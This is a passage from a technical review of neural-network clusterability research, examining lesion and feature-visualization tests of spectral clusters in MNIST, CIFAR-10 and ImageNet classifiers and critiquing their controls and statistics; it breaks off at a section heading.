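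Matching neurons only on the norm of their incoming weights could pair neurons that have very different effects. Filan points out that in networks that replace negative totals with zero, one can multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing what the network computes. For example, a neuron with an incoming norm of 2 and an outgoing norm of 3 can become one with norms of 20 and 0.3. This rescaling doesn't change the product of the two norms, which is 6 in both cases, so matching on the product would be safer.

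Connections are harder to control for. Neurons in the same layer have no weights between them, so a weight-based method groups them by their shared connections to neurons in the layers before and after. Lesioning a cluster of 16 neurons may therefore remove most of the input to a few neurons in the next layer, whereas lesioning 16 random neurons out of 256 removes about a sixteenth of the input to every neuron there, the kind of loss that dropout trains a network to tolerate. The concentrated loss could do more harm even if the neurons in the cluster respond to unrelated things.

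Brain researchers have a partial solution. *Quantifying the influence of biophysical factors in shaping brain communication* describes removing connections from a map of brain activity and comparing the effect with that of 1,000 random removals of the same number of connections. As a stricter check, the researchers also removed rewired sets of connections that preserved each node's degree. This kind of rewiring is the most widely used null model for networks, according to *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*. For neural networks, one could rewire the weight graph while keeping every neuron's degree, cluster the rewired graph, and lesion the resulting groups in the original network. If these groups had Fisher statistics as high as the real ones, the score would reflect how clustering separates strong neurons from weak ones, not the actual wiring.

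Silencing a very active neuron changes the input to the next layer more than silencing a quiet one, so some recent studies of language models match their random controls to the target features by activity. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds randomly chosen features to the control group one at a time until the total activity removed matches that of the target group within a set tolerance. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature with five random ones of similar activation and repeats the comparison within each quarter of the activation range. Removing the target features did more damage than removing their controls even in the lowest quarter, so high activity alone could not explain the difference.

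*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the layer and number of neurons fixed. It shifted the activations of neurons associated with one language, then shifted random neurons by the same amount relative to their normal variation, which had only about 1% of the effect. Other studies still match only layer and number. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. A gap that wide may well remain under better matching, but the gaps behind many of the Fisher statistics are much smaller.

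A stricter control for clusters would draw many random groups of neurons, matched to the subcluster in size and layer, and keep only those whose combined weight strength, average activity and effect on the next layer's input are all within, say, 10% of the subcluster's. Another test is to count how many random neurons must be removed to do the same damage. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing a small set of "keystone" neurons reduced accuracy on four benchmarks to zero, whereas random lesions had to approach 10% of all neurons, a much larger number, to have the same effect.

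Matching controls to a subcluster's weights may hide part of the importance that the test is meant to detect, since training may have made those weights large because the network depends on those neurons. It is better to report comparisons with both matched and ordinary controls. A subcluster that outranks ordinary controls but not matched ones is still important to the network, but not because of how the clustering grouped it. Matching may also be impossible for the largest subclusters. When a subcluster contains half of a layer, a random group of the same size shares about half its neurons on average, and there may be no other group with similar weights and activity.

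## Does switching off a cluster hurt accuracy, or particular classes, more than chance?

Hod and colleagues lesioned the subclusters of five kinds of image classifier. In nearly every case they found more important subclusters than chance would produce, but hardly any sign that subclusters serve particular classes.

Two of the five kinds of network classify handwritten digits from MNIST. One is an MLP with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the other is a small convolutional network (CNN) with three layers of 64 channels. The third kind, a VGG with a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers, classifies CIFAR-10 images. The researchers trained five networks of each of these three kinds. They also tested one pretrained VGG-16 and one pretrained ResNet-18, which has shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. Both sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

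The researchers clustered each kind of network in four ways, for 20 conditions in total. Each cell in the table gives the Fisher statistic, whose chance value is 0.98, followed by the effect measure, which is 1 when a subcluster scores the same as its average control.

| Network | Measure | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
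| MLP, MNIST | Importance | 2.13 / 1.12 | 2.05 / 1.06 | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.69 / 0.93 |
| | Class range | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.03 / 0.69 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Importance | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 0.81 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.46 / 0.94 |
| | Class range | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.94 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.63 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Importance | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.15 / 0.81 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.56 / 0.96 |
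| | Class range | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.27 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.68 | 1.03 / 0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Importance | 2.54 / 1.21 | 2.15 / 1.17 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.66 / 1.06 |
| | Class range | 0.49 / 0.79 | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.88 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Importance | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 0.97 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.98 |
| | Class range | 1.13 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.97 |

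### Some clusters matter unusually much

All 20 Fisher statistics for importance are above 0.98, and 19 are significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception, with a p-value of 0.063, comes from clustering the small CNN layer by layer on its weights. The same method's result on the CIFAR-10 VGG is barely significant, with a p-value of 0.021 against a cut-off of 0.025. The other 18 p-values are all 0.0003 or lower.

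The effect measure is above 1 in only seven conditions. It exceeds 1 by more than two standard errors in only five of those, four of which belong to the VGG-16. The measure's highest value, 1.21, would result if every subcluster did about 50% more damage than its average control. The lowest, 0.68 for the CIFAR-10 VGG, would fit subclusters that do about half as much damage as their controls. The measure's downward bias may account for some of the values below 1. Still, outside the VGG-16 there is little evidence that the typical cluster matters more than a random group, even though some clusters clearly do. A significant result for the whole network is weak evidence about any single cluster, so a researcher who wants to study one cluster should lesion that cluster.

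Clusters built from weights did about as well as clusters built from correlations, with average Fisher statistics for importance of 1.66 and 1.55 respectively. Hod and colleagues call this somewhat unexpected, since the weight graph contains no information about how the network responds to real images. Because rank correlations don't depend directly on the size of the weights, the similar scores also give some reason to doubt that weight-based clusters look important only because they group strong weights together.

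### Measuring damage to particular classes

To see whether a lesion harms some classes more than others, Hod and colleagues compute the loss of accuracy on each class separately and subtract the smallest loss from the largest. The result is the class range. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, with equal numbers of each, and consider three possible lesions:

| Lesion | Loss on cats | Loss on dogs | Overall loss | Class range |
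|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 points | 2 points | 16 points | 28 points |
| B | 16 points | 16 points | 16 points | 0 points |
| C | 30 points | −6 points | 12 points | 36 points |

Lesions A and B do the same damage overall, but only A is class-specific. Lesion C makes the network answer "dog" more often, which improves its accuracy on dogs. C has the widest class range of the three, but it may only have biased the network toward "dog" over "cat" without removing anything that detects cats. A wide class range is therefore a sign of class-specific damage, but it doesn't prove that the cluster's function was to recognize a class.

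### Clusters are often less class-specific than random groups

All 20 effect measures for class range are below 1. Bias in the effect measure cannot fully explain this, because 13 of the 20 Fisher statistics, which depend only on ranks, are also below the chance value. Only two of the Fisher statistics are significantly above it.

The VGG-16 has the lowest statistics, from 0.49 to 0.70. A statistic of 0.49 requires an average percentile of at least 0.61, compared with 0.5 for random groups. The published p-value for importance implies that this clustering had about 80 subclusters. If their ranks were independent, chance would produce a statistic this low less than once in a million attempts. The published p-value for class range is still 1.00 because the one-sided test detects only unusually high statistics.

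The evidence that clusters are important is also strongest for the VGG-16. Lesioning its clusters did more total damage than lesioning random groups of neurons, but the gap between the most and least damaged classes was narrower.

With 1,000 classes, that gap is a noisy measure. ImageNet's usual validation set has 50 images per class. Suppose a lesion changed the outcome for a random tenth of these images, with as many gains as losses. Overall accuracy would stay the same and the lesion would not target any class, but the class range would be about 29 points by chance. This noise affects clusters and controls alike, so it pulls the effect measure towards 1 and can hide real specialization. It doesn't readily explain why clusters rank below random groups. A better test would use half of the images to find the classes that a lesion damages most, and the other half to measure how much accuracy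 those classes lose.

### The exception

The only significant results for class range come from the CIFAR-10 VGG clustered by weights. The Fisher statistic is 1.27 for layer-by-layer clustering and 2.12 for whole-network clustering. The whole-network result has a p-value far below one in a billion, but also the lowest effect measure in the table, 0.41.

A mixture of very class-specific subclusters and inert ones can't produce both numbers by itself. A subcluster that outranks all 19 of its controls must exceed their average, so it scores more than 1 on the effect measure. If the average score is 0.41, at most 41% of the subclusters can have outranked all their controls. The rest must have had small class ranges compared with the controls' average, yet still ranked at least as well as random groups usually do.

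That can happen if most random groups also do very little but a few do great harm, because those few raise the average of the controls without changing most of the ranks. Ties could have the same effect, because if lesioning a subcluster and lesioning its controls both leave every answer unchanged, the subcluster's percentile depends on how the ranking treats equal values. If ties are not responsible, some subclusters in this network are more class-specific than random groups, though most of them don't affect any class very much.

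Hod and colleagues trained this VGG with dropout and a penalty on large weights, and also trained versions without either. In their lesion table, the statistic falls from 2.12 to 1.13 in those versions, which would mean that the exception depends on the training method. However, the same 16 results also appear in their feature visualization table, so one table must contain a copying error. The lesion results are probably the wrong ones, because the small standard errors look more like those of the visualization measures.

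### What lesions of single neurons had found

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) groups these cluster tests with earlier work on single neurons, which had raised the same problem of overall accuracy against accuracy on particular classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a network depends most on its class-selective neurons. If a is a neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, and b is its average for all other classes, its selectivity is

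(a − b) / (a + b).

A neuron whose activation averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that is active only for cats has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's overall performance fell. In MLPs trained on MNIST, a neuron's selectivity barely predicted the drop, with a correlation of 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.43, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less harm.

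*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* measured accuracy on each class separately and found that removing one neuron can greatly lower accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In the AlexNet scene classifier, which has 365 classes, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A neuron's selectivity was a good predictor of its largest effect on any class but a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy.

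Later work mostly disagreed about overall accuracy. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to importance across layers, but found that selective neurons mattered more within a single layer when the researchers removed neurons cumulatively. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found the opposite in a fully trained ResNet-50, where removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing random ones. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found that some neurons matter to most classes, some to a few, and some to none.

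Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead penalized class selectivity during training. This reduced the average selectivity of a ResNet-20 by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. So networks don't have to develop class-selective neurons to classify well. But a network that has learned to use a bed detector can still depend on it, so this finding is consistent with the youth hostel result.

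### Class-specific groups exist

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found groups of neurons whose removal mainly harms recognition of one class. They trained a VGG-16 network to recognize 365 kinds of scene and ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by their importance for recognizing ski resorts. Removing the top 20 reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they repeated the procedure for the other classes, accuracy at telling the targeted class from other scenes fell to 53.0% on average. The researchers chose the neurons using training images and measured the damage on different images, so the drops don't just reflect chance patterns in the images used for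 selection.

Twenty neurons is about the size of a cluster, since 32 clusters would have 16 channels each if they divided 512 evenly. So groups of this size in a VGG-16 can matter a great deal to one class and very little to the rest, at least in a network trained on scenes.

Filan calls the lack of class-specific clusters a negative result and sees some tension with the view that neurons detect meaningful features, since some features should matter more for some classes than for others. But the experiments on single neurons and chosen groups did find such differences between classes. It seems more likely that class-specific groups exist and that spectral clustering doesn't find them.

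### Why clustering might miss them

**Sub-tasks need not match classes.** A network that adds two digits and outputs the last digit of the sum has to read the left-hand digit whatever the answer is. Losing a cluster that reads this digit would harm all ten classes about equally. Damage from losing such clusters could be less concentrated in particular classes than damage from losing random groups, if the random groups included more neurons that matter to only a few classes. This would fit the VGG-16 result, where removing clusters did more damage than removing random groups but spread it more evenly across classes.

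**Each neuron belongs to only one cluster.** Separate clusters therefore can't reproduce the groups that Bau and colleagues found, which overlap heavily. Their groups contain 20 neurons for each of 365 classes, or 7,300 places shared among 512 neurons, so the average neuron is in the top 20 for about 14 classes.

The clustering ignores whether connections are positive or negative, so it may group a neuron that raises the network's score for cats with one that lowers it. A lesion to that cluster would remove both effects, which may partly cancel. This could make a cluster less class-specific than a random group, although the lesion results don't show how often this happens.

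In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used a method that avoids both restrictions. They measured how much each channel of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer, then looked for combinations of channels that tended to contribute together. A channel could belong to several combinations. For black widow spiders, they took the two combinations that best matched the class and removed 2% of the channels. Accuracy fell sharply on black widows but was largely unaffected on other classes.

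Combinations based on activations were less effective, and the researchers had to remove more channels to eliminate a class. These combinations could also overlap, so the advantage must come from measuring what channels do to the output. The comparison with spectral clusters is not quite fair, because Melander and colleagues picked the best combinations for each class, while Hod and colleagues scored every cluster.

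Lange and colleagues also found that grouping neurons by the inputs they respond to produced different clusters from grouping them by their effects on later layers. A correlation graph captures only what neurons respond to, but the damage from a lesion also depends on how the rest of the network uses their signals.

The tests examine clusters one layer at a time. A class may depend on neurons in several layers, so a lesion in one layer might remove too little to matter. The Fisher statistic also averages over all layers, which could dilute class-specific results from the last few layers. But dilution would only bring the statistic closer to 0.98, so it can't explain the VGG-16's score of 0.49.

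**The researcher chooses the number of clusters.** Hod and colleagues usually used 16, but they repeated their experiments on the CIFAR-10 VGG with 8 and 12. The table gives the Fisher statistics for 8, 12 and 16 clusters, in that order.

| Clustering | Importance with 8, 12 and 16 clusters | Class range with 8, 12 and 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.85, 1.63, 1.50 | 1.94, 2.01, 2.12 |
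| Weights, by layer | 1.03, 1.05, 1.15 | 1.17, 1.09, 1.27 |
| Correlations, whole network | 1.49, 1.44, 1.40 | 0.98, 1.04, 0.97 |
| Correlations, by layer | 1.77, 1.57, 1.56 | 0.93, 0.96, 1.03 |

The results are similar for all three numbers of clusters, including the odd result for whole-network clustering by weights. That method's effect measure for class range is even lower with 8 clusters, at 0.27. For layer-by-layer clustering by weights, the evidence of importance is weak throughout, with statistics close to chance at 8 and 12 clusters.

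However, the check covers only a narrow range of cluster numbers and doesn't cover the ImageNet networks, where the problem could be worse. If 32 clusters divided 1,000 classes evenly, each would serve about 31 classes. A network could have many small class-specific groups that only a much finer clustering would separate.

Making the wiring more modular doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned and retrained a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same kind of architecture as language models. Removing 90% of the weights increased the network's clusterability advantage over shuffled copies almost fourfold. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a class circuit, a small set of the network's internal activations that is enough to reproduce its decisions about that class. The average circuit contained 15.0% of these activations before pruning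 and 15.8% afterwards, and circuits for different classes overlapped no less than before.

The circuits did capture what each class depends on. In a separate experiment, Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored those in a class's own circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage to the classes, measured by the log probability the network gave the right answer. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. Zhang also reports that convolutional networks trained to be clusterable had smaller class circuits, but that their clusters were no more specialized for classes.

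## Do the neurons in a cluster respond to the same features?

A cluster that serves no particular class could still be specialized, for example in detecting curves or fur. Hod and colleagues looked for shared features with feature visualization, which generates an image that activates chosen neurons as strongly as possible. In 15 of 20 conditions, clusters scored significantly better on this test than random groups of neurons. Most of the differences were small, and strong or duplicate neurons may explain some of them.

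### Generating an image for a neuron

To visualize a single neuron, a program starts with an image of random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. Images for neurons in early layers tend to show stripes, colours and textures, while those for neurons in later layers tend to show parts of objects. The simplest version often gives patterns that look like noise to a person, so programs usually shift, rotate or rescale the image at random between steps. This favours patterns that still excite the neuron after such changes.

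Hod and colleagues do the same for a whole subcluster. Let aᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron i for image x, before the network replaces negative values with zero. The program searches for the image that maximizes

S(x) = |a₁(x)| + |a₂(x)| + … + |aₙ(x)|.

A convolutional channel has one activation for each position in the image, so the program also sums the absolute values over all positions. The program takes 100 steps to produce each image.

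Because of the absolute values, a strongly negative activation counts as much as a strongly positive one. If one neuron responds to a bright centre and another to a dark centre, the same image can drive both far from zero, so they count as sharing a feature. This is consistent with the clustering methods, which also ignore signs. But a neuron with a negative activation passes only a zero to the next layer, so an image can "excite" a group in this sense even when half of its neurons pass on only zeros.

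### Visualization score and output entropy

The visualization score is the value of S for the finished image. Suppose an image has room for 100 small patterns, and each pattern adds 1 to the total activation of any channel that responds to it. If two channels both respond to wheels, an image full of wheels gives them a score of 200. If one responds to wheels and the other to fur, each pattern activates only one of them, so no image can score more than 100. A high score therefore suggests that the neurons in a group respond to related features.

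The second measure, output entropy, concerns classes. The researchers feed the finished image to the network, which gives each class a probability p, and calculate

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 if the network gives them all equal probability, and 0.50 if it gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Low entropy suggests that the cluster is tied to a class, because the network assigns a high probability to that class for the image that best excites the cluster.

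A cluster of edge detectors could have a high visualization score without having low entropy, since every class of object has edges. A cluster that detects the parts of a car should have both a high visualization score and low entropy.

### Results in five kinds of network

These experiments use the same comparison with 19 random groups as the lesion tests, and the same networks except that VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, replaces ResNet-18. Each table cell gives the Fisher statistic, whose chance value is 0.98, followed by the effect measure. An effect measure above 1 for the visualization score, or below 1 for output entropy, is a sign of coherence.

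| Network | Measure | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Visualization score | 1.32 / 1.00 | 1.21 / 1.02 | 1.34 / 1.02 | 1.36 / 1.03 |
| | Output entropy | 0.92 / 1.11 | 1.23 / 0.93 | 1.15 / 1.00 | 1.12 / 1.01 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Visualization score | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 0.93 | 1.05 / 0.93 |
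| | Output entropy | 0.93 / 1.03 | 0.99 / 1.01 | 0.90 / 1.03 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Visualization score | 1.46 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 2.34 / 1.33 | 2.67 / 1.38 |
| | Output entropy | 0.99 / 1.12 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.08 / 0.95 | 1.12 / 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Visualization score | 1.72 / 1.04 | 1.90 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.07 | 1.85 / 1.06 |
| | Output entropy | 1.19 / 1.00 | 1.06 / 0.99 | 1.07 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
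| VGG-19, ImageNet | Visualization score | 1.91 / 1.06 | 2.23 / 1.10 | 1.87 / 1.05 | 2.01 / 1.08 |
| | Output entropy | 1.03 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.10 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |

All 20 Fisher statistics for the visualization score are above the chance value, and 15 are significant after correction for multiple tests. Of the five that are not significant, four come from the small CNN and one comes from the CIFAR-10 VGG clustered layer by layer on its weights.

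The effect measure for the visualization score is above 1 in 16 conditions, and in 14 of them by more than two standard errors. For importance, it is above 1 by that margin in only five conditions. So the evidence that a typical cluster differs from a random group is stronger for coherence than for importance, but clusters usually differ from random groups only slightly. Outside the CIFAR-10 VGG, the highest value is 1.10, which would result if every subcluster scored about 22% higher than its average control. The CIFAR-10 VGG's correlation clusters have much higher values, 1.33 and 1.38, which correspond to scores about twice as high as the controls'.

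The number of clusters made little difference to this pattern in the CIFAR-10 VGG, the only network in which the researchers varied it. With 8, 12 and 16 clusters, layer-by-layer clustering gave Fisher statistics of 2.72, 2.73 and 2.67 when it used correlations, and 0.83, 0.96 and 1.00 when it used weights.

Output entropy gave much weaker results. Four of its 20 Fisher statistics are significant, three of them in the MLP, but their p-values lie between 0.013 and the cut-off of 0.025. The effect measures fall on both sides of 1. Hod and colleagues conclude that clusters are coherent with respect to input features but not classes, which agrees with their finding for the class range.

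For the ImageNet networks, though, the entropy test may have had little chance of detecting an effect. All eight effect measures are within 0.01 of 1, with standard errors of about 0.001. The VGG-16's whole-network weight clustering had roughly 80 subclusters, so such a small standard error means that a typical subcluster's entropy differed from its controls' average by only about 2%. The entropy of the network's output was therefore almost the same whichever neurons the image was meant to excite. Perhaps no group of neurons is tied to a class, but the images could also be too unlike photographs for the network's output to be informative.

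### Strong neurons can raise the score

The visualization score sums raw activations, so a few strongly activated neurons can dominate it. Suppose we pair the wheel channel with the fur channel, and the wheel channel now responds three times as strongly as before. An image full of wheels gives this pair a score of 300, more than the 200 for the two matched wheel channels, even though the pair has no features in common and the image doesn't activate the fur channel.

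The strength of a neuron's activation is also partly arbitrary, because rescaling its weights can triple its contribution to the score without changing the network's outputs. One could fix this by dividing each neuron's activation by its maximum, measured with an image optimized for that neuron alone. The score would then be the average fraction of their maximums that the neurons reach.

This matters most for clusters built from weights. If the clustering separates strong neurons from weak ones, that alone could raise the Fisher statistic, as it could in the lesion tests. The CIFAR-10 VGG fits this explanation when the whole network is clustered by its weights, with a significant Fisher statistic of 1.46 but an effect measure of only 0.87.

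Sorting is a less likely explanation for the ImageNet results. If clustering only put strong neurons into some groups and weak ones into others, the gains and losses would roughly cancel, and the effect measure would average 1 or slightly less. It could rise above 1 only if the strong neurons ended up mainly in small clusters. All eight ImageNet conditions are above 1, by about 9 to 40 standard errors going by the rounded figures. The neurons in these clusters probably have more in common than random neurons, although the optimized images raise their total activation by only about 9% to 22% more than that of random neurons.

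### Correlation clusters have a head start

A high score is less informative for a cluster built from correlations than for one built from weights, because the neurons in a correlation cluster already vary together over real images. Correlation clusters should also score higher than weight-based clusters if the weights poorly predict which neurons share features.

Hod and colleagues report no clear difference between clustering by weights and clustering by correlations between activations. This holds for the four kinds of ImageNet network, where the average Fisher statistic for the visualization score is 1.55 with either method. In the fifth kind, the CIFAR-10 VGG, the average is 1.23 with weights and 2.51 with correlations. By this measure, the weights are as good a guide to shared features as the activations in the ImageNet networks, but a much worse one in the CIFAR-10 VGG.

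### Duplicate neurons

A cluster can also be coherent because its neurons are near-copies of one another, so an image that excites one excites them all. Clustering is likely to group such copies together. Hod and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two replies.

Their first reply is that clustering by correlations should find duplicates better than clustering by weights, yet correlation clusters are not reliably more coherent or important. The CIFAR-10 VGG fits this argument poorly, since its correlation clusters are much more coherent. The reply is also weak for the other networks, because two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights have identical edges in the weight graph, and spectral clustering will normally place them in the same cluster. If both methods found most of the duplicates, their scores would be similar too.

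The second reply relies on an experiment. Dropout encourages a network to store the same information in several neurons, and a penalty on large weights encourages each neuron to draw on many others. Networks trained without either should contain fewer duplicate neurons. The researchers trained versions of the CIFAR-10 VGG this way and report that their clusters were more important and coherent in many cases.

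The published figures don't support this reply. They are the 16 results that appear in both the lesion table and the visualization table, and Filan's dissertation, which appeared later, reprints both tables without correcting the error. If the figures belong to the visualization table, as seems likely, the visualization scores changed as follows:

| Clustering of the CIFAR-10 VGG | With dropout and weight penalty | Without either |
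|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.46 / 0.87 | 1.27 / 1.03 |
| Weights, by layer | 1.00 / 1.01 | 0.94 / 0.99 |
| Correlations, whole network | 2.34 / 1.33 | 1.48 / 1.03 |
| Correlations, by layer | 2.67 / 1.38 | 1.76 / 1.05 |

All four Fisher statistics are lower without regularization. The correlation clusters drop the most, from about twice their controls' average to less than 11% above it. One would expect this if duplicates had produced much of their coherence, though removing dropout and the weight penalty may change a network in other ways. Some coherence remains, with Fisher statistics of 1.48 and 1.76, so duplicates may not explain all of it. If the figures belong to the lesion table instead, there is no evidence about the visualization scores of unregularized networks.

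A more direct check would be to find sets of neurons whose activations are almost perfectly correlated, keep one neuron from each set, and repeat the test on the remaining neurons.

### Clusters that look at one digit

Hod and colleagues also give an example that makes coherence easier to understand. They trained MLPs on halves-MNIST, a data set they made by squeezing two handwritten digits to half their width and placing them side by side. The network has to add the digits and give the last digit of the sum, so the answer for a 7 and a 6 is 3. A person would probably read each digit separately before adding them, and the researchers wanted to see whether clusters in the first layer also process the two digits separately.

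The visualization score would be a poor test here because an image can combine any left-hand pattern with any right-hand pattern. A cluster that mixes neurons for the two sides could therefore score as high as a cluster devoted to one side. For this example, the researchers instead adapted a method from Watanabe's *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (2018).

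Watanabe calculates the correlation between a hidden neuron's activation and each pixel over a whole data set. With digit images of 14 by 14 pixels, this gives 196 correlations, which form a picture of what raises and lowers the neuron's activation. Ten more correlations, one for each output, show which digits the neuron is correlated with. The method then repeatedly merges neurons with similar correlations into larger clusters and uses each cluster's average correlations to describe its role.

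Some clusters had a clear role, such as one that responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7, and whose activation correlated positively with the output for 6 and negatively with the output for 7. Other roles were less clear. A cluster whose picture had the shape of a 9 mainly affected the recognition of 2, and one of its two parts correlated only weakly with every output. Watanabe formed the clusters from these same correlations, so the neurons in a cluster were bound to have similar pictures. Hod and his co-authors use only the pictures, and apply them to clusters found by spectral clustering.

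Averaging the pictures in a cluster can go wrong if two neurons respond to the same thing in opposite ways. If one picture is the exact negative of the other, their average is blank, even though the neurons are closely related. The solution is to align the signs first. For each neuron, the program adds up the cosine similarities between its picture v and those of the other neurons in the group:

cᵢ = Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖), over all j other than i.

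A cosine similarity is 1 for pictures with the same pattern and −1 for exact negatives. For each neuron, the program adds up the similarities between its picture and the others in the group, and reverses the picture's sign if the sum is below zero. With two copies of a picture and one negative, for example, the negative has a sum of −2, so the program flips it. Each flip raises the total similarity within the group. Hod and colleagues go through all the neurons 20 times and then take the average. They also use rank correlations instead of ordinary ones, as they do when building graphs.

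Almost all the clusters had pictures concentrated on one half of the image. The researchers compared each cluster with four random groups of the same size, whose pictures were less one-sided, but they did this only by eye. It would have been better to measure one-sidedness with a simple number, such as the difference between the average absolute correlations in the two halves divided by their sum, and to use many more random groups.

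One-sided clusters are also unsurprising if the individual neurons are one-sided. In an MLP, the graph includes the input pixels, so clustering tends to group first-layer neurons that have strong connections to the same pixels. The pictures do show that the first layer contains neurons for each side, which the task does not require every layer to have. An appendix describes a layer that could complete the sum once the network has recognized the digits. It has 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits, and each neuron adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both of its digits are present. Every neuron in that layer depends on both halves of the image, so a test for one-sided clusters would find none there, even though the layer has an obvious function.

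### Can people read the images?

Researchers can calculate an optimized image's visualization score without interpreting the image. But the score doesn't identify the feature the neurons share, so anyone who wants to know what a cluster detects will naturally look at the image. Several experiments have tested how much people learn about single neurons from such images.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people example images that strongly or weakly excited a channel of Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier, and asked them which of two new photographs would excite the channel more. Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimized images and 92% of the time when they were photographs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were also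 faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

Optimized images helped people identify the cause of a neuron's response slightly, but no more than photographs did. Photographs might have been less useful because a photograph of a dog's eye, for example, usually contains the rest of the dog. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering one of two patches in a photograph and asking people which version would excite the neuron more. Accuracy was 67% with optimized images, about the same with photographs, and 60% with no examples.

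People's accuracy depends heavily on which photographs they are tested on. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, first tested people on photographs with the most extreme activations. Photographs were again more helpful as examples than optimized images in every network where they compared the two. They then made the task slightly harder in two networks by drawing the strongly activating test photographs from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, and accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance. An optimized image shows the extreme of a neuron's range, and people can't infer much from it about the neuron's ordinary behaviour.

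### Does the network treat the images normally?

The visualization score itself can also be misleading, because the image that activates a cluster most may be unlike any of the network's usual inputs. Neurons that respond together to that image might not respond together to photographs.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added units to a ResNet-50 layer that stay inactive for ordinary photographs but switch on when an optimized image activates the layer unusually strongly. All 512 channels in the layer then produced nearly the same optimized image, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change. Any group of channels in that layer would therefore look coherent by the visualization score.

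Ordinary networks don't contain such deliberate tricks, so the researchers also examined an unmodified Inception V1. They optimized an image for each output class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations for the "cat" image were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as to those for photographs of unrelated things. Similarity increased only in the last third. The network classified the optimized image correctly, but processed it largely differently from photographs of the same class.

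Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the images with the highest and lowest activations, and the values they produce, are not enough for any method to reliably predict how an unknown network will respond to other images. Many functions have the same maximum and minimum but differ everywhere else. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

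The random control groups remove part of this problem, because their images are just as artificial. If a cluster outscores its controls, a single artificial image can excite its neurons unusually well. But this doesn't show that the neurons share a feature of real photographs. The data used to build the graph already provide some evidence of that for correlation clusters, but the visualization score provides none for weight clusters, where the result would be more interesting.

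### Measuring coherence with photographs

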